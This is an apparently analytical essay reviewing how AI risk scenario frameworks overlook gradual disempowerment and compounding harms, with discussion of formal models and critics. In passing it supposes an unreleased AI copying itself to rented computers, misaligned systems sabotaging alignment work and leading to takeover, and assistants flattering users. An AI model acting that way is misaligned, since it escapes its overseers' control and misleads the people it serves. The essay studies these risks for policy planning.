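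There were too many combinations to write 512 scenarios, so CFG looked at pairs and triplets of parameters and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Two of the discarded pairs are close to the moderate combinations that worry critics. One combined AI that cannot speed up research with alignment methods that don't scale. CFG reasoned that AI would then be less capable, so misalignment would matter less. The other combined the same limited AI with an escalating race between the US and China, which CFG called unrealistic because governments would not see such AI as a national security priority. This second judgement now looks too confident, since GO-Science wrote in June 2026 that rising capabilities increasingly drive "arms race" dynamics, "as we see today".

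CFG grouped the surviving combinations into about ten stories, merging variations that did not fundamentally change a story. After expert review, it settled on five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* presents these scenarios using only two variables, speed and concentration. The page links to the method, but readers who see only the page would not know that CFG had considered 25 factors.

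One of the ten endings, "Decentralised mayhem", comes close to a pathway of compounding harms. A research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and hackers exploit the uncensored versions. Ransomware hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments while disinformation spreads, trust in news falls, and relations between the major powers worsen. AI progress up to that point has been gradual, and no single system takes over. But governments build new defences and the story ends in wary stability, so CFG does not explore what would happen if those defences failed.

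The expert review also led CFG to restore a moderate outcome. CFG had assumed that an arms race between states would lead to open conflict. Reviewers pointed out that it might settle into a long, tense standoff, so the team wrote an ending for each. But reviewers could only correct the stories the team had chosen to write. CFG acknowledges that it deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and changes within particular sectors, where many slow pathways would begin.

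### Crises with a beginning

Mengesha and colleagues started from four classes of threat instead of from uncertainties: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each class has its own three axes. The axes for loss of control are whether AI is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Each axis has two settings, which makes 32 combinations across the four classes, although the pilot library holds slightly fewer scenarios.

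These axes can describe some slow pathways. Gradual disempowerment would fit as a loss of control with diffuse AI, intangible harm and no self-improvement. A slow drift of power towards a few companies would fit as an unintended concentration of power in which every actor has proper authority and people approve each step.

The rules for filling the cells leave less room for gradual threats, because they favour threats with clear triggers or tangible harms. Mengesha and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment when explaining this preference, so they seem to have set such cases aside knowingly.

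Their rule of keeping the most severe scenario when several fit a combination could favour gradual disempowerment, which would get their highest severity rating if it ended in a permanent loss of human influence. The rule works against compounding harms, because a disinformation campaign or a wave of fraud looks minor beside a pandemic if a planner considers each separately.

The rating procedure also suits sudden events. For each action a government might take, such as shutting down an AI system, the raters look through a scenario for the earliest moment when a government acting in good faith would both know it should act and agree to do so. In a slow decline, people may dispute every such moment until it is too late. The raters also assume a generally competent government, so the procedure can't represent a pathway in which that competence fails.

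A small pilot hints at this limit. In a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race", raters identified no capability that a government would find indispensable in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that their list of government capabilities may have a gap, or that the problem may not be a matter for acute response. The result is tentative because raters covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities and rated none more than twice.

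What these frameworks keep and leave out makes sense given their purpose, which is to identify what a government must be able to do at short notice. If an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it, and an agency with the legal power to cut off the computers would have to take charge. A government can plan these steps only if the scenario includes an event to respond to.

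Fixing the axes in advance is also reasonable, because a set of scenarios can be biased and declared axes at least make the bias visible. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their choice of classes and axes sets "the boundary of what can be found at all", and that another team would have drawn it elsewhere. When they compared their library with GO-Science's five futures, every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but most suited Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

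### Why a middle setting is not enough

One remedy is to write scenarios for the middle of the range, as some frameworks do. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The futures in which progress slows or continues lie between the two extremes.

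This framework has nine dimensions, each scoring AI on a different ability, such as language, creativity or physical manipulation. The main scenarios assume that all nine abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, so these scenarios effectively vary along one dimension. Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants that relax this assumption, including "Forgetful AI", which falls behind in learning and memory, and "Digital Only AI", which falls behind in physical tasks.

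All of these variants concern what AI can do. The paper treats regulation, public opinion and ownership as influences that could speed up or slow down AI, and refers readers to other OECD work for more detail. That scope is reasonable for a study of AI capabilities, but a planner can't learn from the middle scenarios whether courts, regulators or elections still work.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also includes a middle scenario. Its model calculates growth, wages and unemployment from an assumed path of AI progress in three scenarios: modest, substantial and extreme. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8% by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4%. The median answers in the paper's survey of US adults were consistent with that scenario, so the idea of a moderate future is far from neglected.

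The model tracks one quantity that matters for gradual disempowerment, workers' share of national income, which falls from 60% to 45% in the extreme scenario. But a society could lose political influence over AI without any change in the model's economic figures. A middle setting helps only if the framework also has a dimension or outcome that would show the harm.

### How each pathway goes missing

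The three main frameworks lose the four candidate pathways in different ways.

| Pathway | GO-Science | CFG | Mengesha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No axis; a detail in Transformation Economy | No parameter; job loss and rapid uptake cut as downstream | A suitable combination exists, but selection favours clear triggers |
| Compounding smaller harms | No axis; separate details in Slow Burn | No parameter; a detail in "Decentralised mayhem" | More severe single threats take priority |
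| Correlated failure | No axis; a detail in Open Frontier | No parameter | No axis for shared models or suppliers |
| Institutional erosion | No axis; details in several scenarios | No parameter | Ratings assume a competent government |

The most common problem is a missing axis, which is also the hardest for a reader to notice. Reliance on extremes is clearest in GO-Science's original method. Screening does the most damage in CFG's method, because the team discarded specific combinations of limited AI with bad conditions. An attentive official would find nearly all of the pathways in GO-Science's work, though not as futures to plan for, so "missing" is too strong a word for most of them.

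### The case for a short list

None of the designers claims to cover everything. GO-Science writes that the real future will combine elements of several scenarios, and that some important issues may appear in none of them. CFG presents its method as a record of its own choices rather than a procedure for others to copy. It aimed for at most ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming policymakers.

GO-Science also wants departments to plan from the same baseline. Officials in health, defence and education can discuss the same five futures, which they couldn't do if each department had picked its own from hundreds. The scenarios are broad for the same reason, and GO-Science expects departments to add the detail that matters to them.

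A stress test doesn't need a complete list of scenarios. If a plan fails in one of five very different scenarios, officials have found a weakness even if that scenario never happens. GO-Science also suggests adding shocks to each scenario: a policy fails that everyone expected to work, a trend stops that everyone expected to continue, or something happens that nobody expected. In one of its examples, safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose AI system across all its uses. A team that did this thoroughly could add institutional erosion back into the scenarios without giving it its own axis.

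The designers' case is stronger if the same measures help in most futures, because leaving out a scenario then does little harm. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues ranked measures under several rules, such as preferring those that never backfire or those with no substitute. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) describe an approach in which governments reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to adapt, instead of relying on estimates of how likely each danger is. A government could do much of that without having imagined the pathway it ends up facing.

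However, the pilot ranked measures against a library of mostly acute crises, so it cannot show that they would also stop a slow decline. Joint action by governments might help in both cases, but the power to shut down an AI system within hours would do little for a country whose officials no longer know how to work without it.

Details can also be lost when people adapt the scenarios. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set for its own planning. According to GO-Science, the department assumed high AI capability and kept three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was sensible because it wanted to know how the health system would cope with advanced AI. But it left out Open Frontier, the scenario that mentions cascading failures among AI agents, which are an obvious concern for a health service full of connected agents. The department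 did ask clinicians, regulators and other experts whether its scenarios were complete, so someone may have raised the danger anyway.

### The moving meaning of moderate

The frameworks also have different midpoints. GO-Science says its scores are relative to the state of AI when it wrote them and to what seems plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use.

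Scores from different years are therefore not comparable. In the 2023 set, AI Disrupts the Workforce scored 4 for capability with what GO-Science called "capable narrow AI systems". Its successor, Transformation Economy, scores only 3, although its AI is much more capable and matches an average person at most cognitive tasks.

Different teams also disagree about what counts as extreme at the same point in time. Korinek and colleagues call a future extreme if AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In GO-Science's middle setting for capability, AI can automate most of the tasks that a remote worker could perform. The two futures are not identical, because AI may not do all the work it can do, but GO-Science's middle setting is clearly close to Korinek and colleagues' extreme.

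The low ends of scenario ranges are quickly becoming outdated. Hobbs and colleagues based their stalled future on evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that AI would level off at about twice its ability at the time. For software, that meant completing tasks that take a person four hours, with success more than half the time. By February 2026, when they published, leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours at a similar success rate, according to figures that GO-Science cites from the evaluation group METR. In software at least, the bottom of the OECD range was already out of date when it was published.

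The low end of GO-Science's capability axis, a score of 1, stayed plausible a little longer. It describes AI in 2030 as outperforming experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and cybersecurity, but still weak at producing new insights and unable to drive breakthroughs on its own. AI far outperforms experts in mathematics only at a score of 3. By the end of 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, so they had already passed the low end in that field. Other parts of the description, such as the inability to keep learning after release, may still hold. A score of 1 is therefore partly obsolete four years early, and the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios both depend on it.

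If GO-Science redrew the axis today, it would probably raise both the low end and the middle. AI that now counts as moderately capable might then score 1 or 2, and a more powerful system would score 3. A pathway that needed the more powerful system would then be classed as "moderate", even though it worked the same way as before.

For this reason, a claim that a catastrophe can happen without an extreme value is clear only if the scale is specified. On GO-Science's June 2026 scale, the AI in Transformation Economy is moderate. By 2023 standards it would probably have been near the top, so someone using those standards could fairly object that gradual disempowerment does depend on an extreme.

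## Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) trace this pathway to ordinary incentives. In their account, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another to AI because each handover benefits them. No AI system plots against people, and AI capabilities never leap suddenly. Whether the pathway avoids extreme conditions depends on the details of the argument.

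### What keeps societies on people's side

Economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without people. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

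AI could weaken both kinds of influence at once. A strike achieves little if the employer can run the business without the strikers, and an employer who will never need them back has no reason to pay for their training.

The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of GDP has been about 60% for more than a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches workers and companies have less reason to serve them. Firms may have little choice about adopting AI, because a company in which people review every decision could lose to one that lets AI decide. The change also speeds up once students and employers expect AI to take over an occupation, because they stop investing in the skills for it and people become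 easier to replace.

The first effects may look like good news. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the US would raise average wages while reducing labour's share of income, so an official who tracked only wages might see nothing wrong for years. Official figures show that labour's share had already fallen from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, so it is less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

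Culture has so far depended on people too. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and stories as competing variants that spread from person to person. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them or loses them to other ideologies, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on most culture, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it.

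A small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting.

Governments rely on people for taxes, as soldiers and police, and as officials who interpret the law. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which fund themselves with oil or similar revenue. Rulers who don't depend on taxing their citizens have less reason to listen to them, and tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect elsewhere. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, a risk that a government with automated forces would no longer face. Elections might continue even as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft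 them and what existing law means.

### How one loss leads to another

The three systems may correct one another, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same channels. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their economic power to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

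Even a successful correction can leave people vulnerable in a new way. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People can now buy what they need, but their income comes from a government that no longer relies on them for revenue. If it later ignores them, they can't pressure it by withholding taxes or labour.

Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in other remedies. Government control of AI-generated media would give officials power over what citizens believe, while more direct democracy would expose the government to AI's effects on public opinion.

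These links between systems are the interaction that matters most for low-dimensional frameworks. Losing wages does limited damage if the government still needs its citizens, as does automated policing if citizens still fund the government. Together, they could leave people with very little leverage.

Accounts differ on where the loop starts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because people draw from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that a distorted culture leads to bad politics and then to bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and so distorts culture further. The paper presents social media algorithms as proof that AI can already shift elections and erode trust in institutions, but its only support is one work from 2014, which is thin evidence for such a broad claim.

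### Why people might not get their influence back

A society in which people have little influence has not necessarily suffered an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human influence from 0 to 1 and notes that a low score describes only one moment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be permanent mainly because AI would remove a limit that has applied to every past regime. Even the worst governments needed people to staff their armies and grow their food, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI did this work instead, a system could fail to meet those needs indefinitely.

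RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, adds three obstacles to recovery. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complex and expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares dependence on AI to dependence on a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. It also argues that rivals would outmatch a country whose armed forces gave up AI.

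Some of these obstacles are stronger than others. Lost skills and high costs might only delay recovery, because people can relearn skills and pay for an expensive transition. The loss looks permanent only if someone or something powerful resists the recovery, or if competition between countries puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage.

### Could loyal AI assistants prevent it?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most of this danger depends on AI being misaligned. People with truthful and highly capable AI assistants could ask them whether their choices were leading to their own disempowerment. The leaders of the most important countries and companies could do the same, and there would be few enough of them to strike a deal. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about a tenth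 as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. An AI system that faithfully serves a media company, for example, may produce whatever keeps people watching. They also propose, among other remedies, AI delegates that represent people's interests. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would get such assistants and listen to them, and whether the assistants could compete with less scrupulous ones.

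Davidson tried to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing more control to AI. Those who insist on honest assistants deploy AI less eagerly, so they become a shrinking minority.

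Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned, but not so badly that it seeks power. Davidson also suspects that this middle state is unstable. Developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and systems aligned well enough to help would make their successors better aligned. Systems that sabotaged the work would lead to the familiar takeover scenario. If Davidson is right, societies would pass quickly through the middle of a safety axis, and a framework that shows only its two ends would lose little. Davidson allows for exceptions, such as a world that learns how to align AI but chooses not to make it truthful.

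### Could owners and voters keep control?

Property might preserve human influence even after wages disappear. Davidson points out that people would still own companies, land and computers, and would receive the income from them. AI could invest that income for them, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. Economic power would stay with humans, although it would become highly concentrated because few people own much.

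Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical counterexample from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy had a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, whereas someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if the state stops enforcing their property rights.

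In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares future owners to a king who may nominally own everything and hold absolute power, yet end up as a figurehead with little room to act. In the same way, a small group of humans might legally own a machine economy hundreds of times larger than today's without deciding what it does. Duvenaud adds that this outcome is not certain, since keeping humans alive would be very cheap. English kings are a poor example of quiet decline, however, because they lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

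If Davidson is right, the likely result is rule by a small group of people. That would still be bad for everyone else, but a framework with an axis for the concentration of power would already cover it. The framework might be wrong, however, about how power became concentrated. Accounts of concentrated power usually involve someone seizing it, but here a few owners could gain it through markets and politics without ever trying to take it.

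A slow process also gives voters time. Davidson expects people to understand the problem much better as it unfolds, and to have powerful AI to help them respond. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how they could lose that chance. In its scenario, the first politicians and firms to delegate decisions to AI do well, which encourages others to follow. Later, a company board overrules its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of this is.

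### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios are too passive. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the process and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. The paper's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than those earlier workers.

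People can resist AI before it becomes powerful. Jedlička defines a *social singularity* as an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, the point at which AI development passes some dramatic threshold. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to transform everything could start a political movement strong enough to redirect or stop AI development, and so help prevent that transformation.

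Jedlička expects the European Union, with its tradition of worker protection, to absorb job losses differently from the United States or China. Within a country, people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy could form separate political blocs. These differences are hard to reconcile with the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

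"Gradual Disempowerment" discusses whether governments, markets and culture could correct one another, and argues that many corrections would backfire, so the criticism that it considers only reinforcing feedback is a little unfair. But the paper says little about organised resistance, beyond suggesting that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it.

Jedlička's examples are also weak evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also accepts that some futures might still end in disempowerment, perhaps after a long period that looks just as Kulveit and colleagues describe. The critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but much less reason to expect a good outcome.

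Backlash could also make corner scenarios misleading. If AI eliminated half of all jobs in two years, voters might force a ban. If it eliminated them over twenty years, one occupation at a time, each group of workers might be too small to stop it. Disempowerment would then happen only at a moderate speed, which no corner scenario includes. However, nobody has shown that AI works this way, and Jedlička notes that protest movements can grow rapidly even when the grievance grows slowly.

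### What formal models add

Several researchers have expressed parts of the argument mathematically. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to track *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

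If a committee of five people decides by majority vote, any three members can win, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions. If an AI system replaces one member, only four of the ten are still entirely human. If AI replaces two, only one is, even though people still hold three of the five seats. A modest change in who holds the seats can therefore cause a much larger change in who holds power.

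Power can also shift without any change in the seats, through what Moon and Boudreaux call *agenda control*. AI selects the options that people vote on, and the voters never learn what it left out. At the end point of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could in principle consist of three executives, so its members matter as much as its size. The model provides a way to measure the loss of human influence but does not forecast how quickly it will happen.

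Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, does give dates. The model assumes that an institution's ability to challenge AI decisions, $C$, changes each year according to

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - 0.08\,D_t - 0.09\,U_t)$$

where $D_t$ is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, and $U_t$ is 1 if their own decision-making ability goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining ability each year, and half of it in under four years. Sahoo reports that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With slower or faster rates of decay, the range widens to between 8 and 50 years.

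Sahoo considers the result robust because a point of no return appears at every rate tested. But in the equation, ability can only stay level or fall, so if an institution keeps delegating a fixed share of its decisions, its ability will eventually drop below any threshold, whatever the rates. The equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under the paper's proposed reforms.

The supporting evidence is weak too. Sahoo calculates that US federal spending on prevention fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024, but the figure covers only one country, and most of the period predates widespread use of AI. Sahoo also puts the 2007 figure of $150 billion at about 86% of total federal spending, which cannot be right because the government spent trillions that year.

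*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) allows for recovery. In this model, people's capacity to adapt grows when they explore problems themselves and declines when AI explores for them. Above a critical level of AI assistance, capacity falls to zero wherever it starts. Below that level, a society stays capable if its capacity starts above a threshold, but with the same amount of AI, a society that has slipped below the threshold declines to zero. This is the clearest formal example of a moderate pathway, because it combines moderate AI assistance with moderately weakened skills. The paper derives this pattern from theory, not from observations of real societies, and the pattern depends on the assumption that capacity builds on itself.

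*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model with the opposite implication. It assumes that good decisions combine general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of one's own situation. People who learn for themselves also add to the shared knowledge, but they learn less when AI can advise them. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. The danger is therefore at the high end of an axis for AI accuracy.

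Economic models disagree about how far labour's position would fall. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the human share of all labour income, including what AI labour earns. It assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. Suppose the decay constant is 2, AI's wage can rise at most to the original human wage, and people do whatever work AI does not. Humans then receive 82% of labour income when AI does a quarter of the work, 37% when it does half and 9% when it does three quarters. Most of the loss comes between a quarter and three quarters, but only because the model assumes such a steep fall in wages. Since the owners of the AI systems collect what those systems earn, the measure shows workers losing power to owners, which is closer to Davidson's picture than to Kulveit's.

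By contrast, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lets automation create new tasks for people. Labour's share of national income dips as AI spreads and then settles at about 60% in the balanced case, or about 40% if no new tasks appear. The paper describes some of its settings as illustrative, so these are not forecasts. But even 40% is far above the near-zero share that Kulveit and colleagues consider possible, and it would leave workers some bargaining power.

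### Does it need an extreme?

Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". The loss would come from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", which many small advances could together produce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with them, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" here is a lot like "slow takeoff", which is slow only compared with the standard story. He sees the challenge as keeping control when AI is ahead of people in essentially every domain, and by a growing margin.

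The explanation of permanence also supports this extreme reading. Past regimes remained vulnerable because they needed people, so a permanent loss seems to require AI that can replace nearly all soldiers, officials and workers. Other researchers assume similarly powerful AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that labour's share of income will fall steeply as AI takes over all essential production, research and decision-making. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) begins its version of the pathway with "AIs with general capabilities", which displace human labour until people cannot afford to live.

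On a moderate reading, people lose the ability to change course long before AI can do everything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win business even though their work fits human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could start to drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs. Rentier states also show that a government can become less responsive to its citizens while it still needs many of them. But those states have not made their citizens permanently powerless, so they are evidence only for the early part of the process.

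The extreme reading is better supported as an explanation of how the loss becomes permanent, and the moderate reading as an explanation of how it begins. It is unclear whether a society could commit itself to the extreme outcome while conditions were still moderate. The model with a threshold for human capacity shows how this could happen, but nobody knows whether real institutions have such a threshold or where it lies.

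On the extreme reading, a framework with axes for capability and labour displacement already includes the right combination of high capability and high displacement, but it may misidentify the source of the danger. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even to AI that does what its developers want, so their catastrophe could sit near the safe end of a safety axis, where planners tend to put their most hopeful futures. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, by contrast, combines the highest scores for capability and labour displacement with the lowest for security. A planner who relied on it could conclude that making AI secure would remove most of the danger.

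On the moderate reading, the most important years fall in the middle of both axes, and a labour axis alone would not reveal them. Two countries that lost the same number of jobs would score the same on that axis, even if one still depended on its citizens' taxes while the other lived on revenue from AI companies and no longer had a strong reason to listen to its people.

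## Arguments that smaller AI harms can combine into a catastrophe

The second candidate, compounding smaller harms, would begin as many separate problems, such as fraud, job losses and cyberattacks. A society could probably cope with any one of them, but the philosophers Adam Bales and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have each argued that together they could lead to an existential catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, is a single process in which people hand over more and more to AI.

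### Three claims about a polycrisis

A *polycrisis* is a set of harms that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, builds the pathway from three claims: AI causes several distinct harms; these harms interact and do much more damage together than they would separately; and the combined damage either causes an existential catastrophe or is bad enough to count as one.

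NASA's engineers study any failure that seems plausible enough, without first proving that it will occur, and Bales wants to treat AI the same way. Bales does not argue that smaller AI harms will combine into a catastrophe, or even that they probably will.

The argument applies to a world that meets three conditions over the coming decades. First, many governments, companies and other human institutions hold power, and no single actor can defy the others if they unite against it. Second, change accelerates, but people can still follow it, at least with AI tools and more agile institutions. Third, AI agents become common, but none pursues its goal without limit, unlike the hypothetical AI that conquers the world to make paperclips.

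Together, these conditions rule out the extreme end of all three recurring dimensions: total concentration of power, a takeoff too fast for any response, and a complete loss of human control. This makes the polycrisis model a cleaner test of the worry about moderate pathways than gradual disempowerment, which may depend on AI that can replace nearly everyone. The test is less clean on other scales, because Bales also assumes that AI will equal or exceed people at many tasks and become central to the economy, military affairs and research. GO-Science would probably score that world high on adoption, and perhaps on capability.

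Bales lists seven harms. Four are mostly forms of misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. The others are accidents, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The first claim is the easiest to accept, because it requires only some of these harms and most of them already exist without AI. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, for example, cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million. AI must still make matters worse than they would otherwise have been, but Bales notes that it could do so even while making fewer mistakes than people, if each mistake brings down a whole connected system instead of one component.

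### How one harm could worsen another

The second claim requires more than several harms arriving together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that expected losses simply add up:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_1 + L_2] = \mathbb{E}[L_1] + \mathbb{E}[L_2]$$

This holds even if the two harms always occur together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of costing £1 billion. The expected total is £200 million whether or not they coincide. The expected total rises only if one harm makes another larger or more likely.

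Bales mentions two direct links of this kind. Cyberattacks might leak the knowledge needed to make weapons that AI helped develop, and inequality might alienate people and make them easier targets for disinformation. Bales does not go through the 21 possible pairs of the seven harms, but relies on a more general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to challenges and so worsen all the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen, some much better supported than others.

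One argument is that unemployment and inequality undermine the social contract. Bales draws on 2023 books by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In broad terms, the theory is that rising inequality makes more people compete for elite positions. Those who fail turn against the existing elite and recruit supporters among the alienated public, and the conflict weakens the state. This is a serious historical theory about inequality in general, so it applies to AI only if AI makes inequality much worse.

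Harms can also exhaust a government's capacity to respond. During the Covid pandemic, the UK's health system had little spare capacity at peak times, and researchers have studied "disaster fatigue" in communities that suffer one disaster after another. This argument has better evidence than the other three because this kind of overload has happened, but the evidence doesn't show whether AI would cause emergencies on that scale.

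Bales's argument about elites is weaker. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and live in gated communities, so they may not notice how AI is harming everyone else or feel much need to act. Jared Diamond has argued that insulated elites contributed to the collapse of past societies. But private hospitals use the same power grid as public ones, and money offers limited protection against a pandemic.

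Finally, disinformation could leave people misinformed, distrustful and unable to agree on what the problems are. Bales cites no evidence that this reduces a society's capacity to respond, and notes that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results by early 2025. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) rates false claims by the harm they could do, including serious unrest, vigilante violence and damage to the public's dealings with the police and courts. The ratings account for repeated exposure to similar claims, which is one way small harms could accumulate, but a claim could score highly without having hurt anyone.

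Some of these effects could form loops. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society, the disruption costs people their jobs, unemployment alienates them, and alienated people believe more disinformation. The danger depends on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose that every trip around the loop adds a fraction $r$ of the harm that the previous trip added. An initial harm $h$ then grows to

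$$h\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{h}{1 - r}$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. The loop doubles the harm if $r$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if $r$ is 0.9. At 1 or above, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Modest links can therefore have drastic effects, but only if they are nearly as strong as the harm that sets them off. Bales gives no estimate of their strength.

### Small disruptions and a modest trigger

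Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe *decisive*. In this picture, a single superintelligent system connected to every important part of society causes a catastrophe abruptly. Each resource the system gains makes the next one easier to get.

The alternative is *accumulative* risk, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that each affect only some parts of society. These disruptions interact and gradually make markets, democratic institutions and networks of trust less resilient, though there may be local recoveries. Eventually society becomes so fragile that a modest shock starts a cascade of failures, and civilisation collapses irreversibly.

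The shock can be modest because most of the damage comes from the state of the system it hits. A power grid with spare capacity can lose one station without much trouble. In a grid near its limit, the same loss may overload the remaining stations and make them fail one after another.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, and years of disinformation prevent people from cooperating to restore order. Governments are too busy at home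 to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

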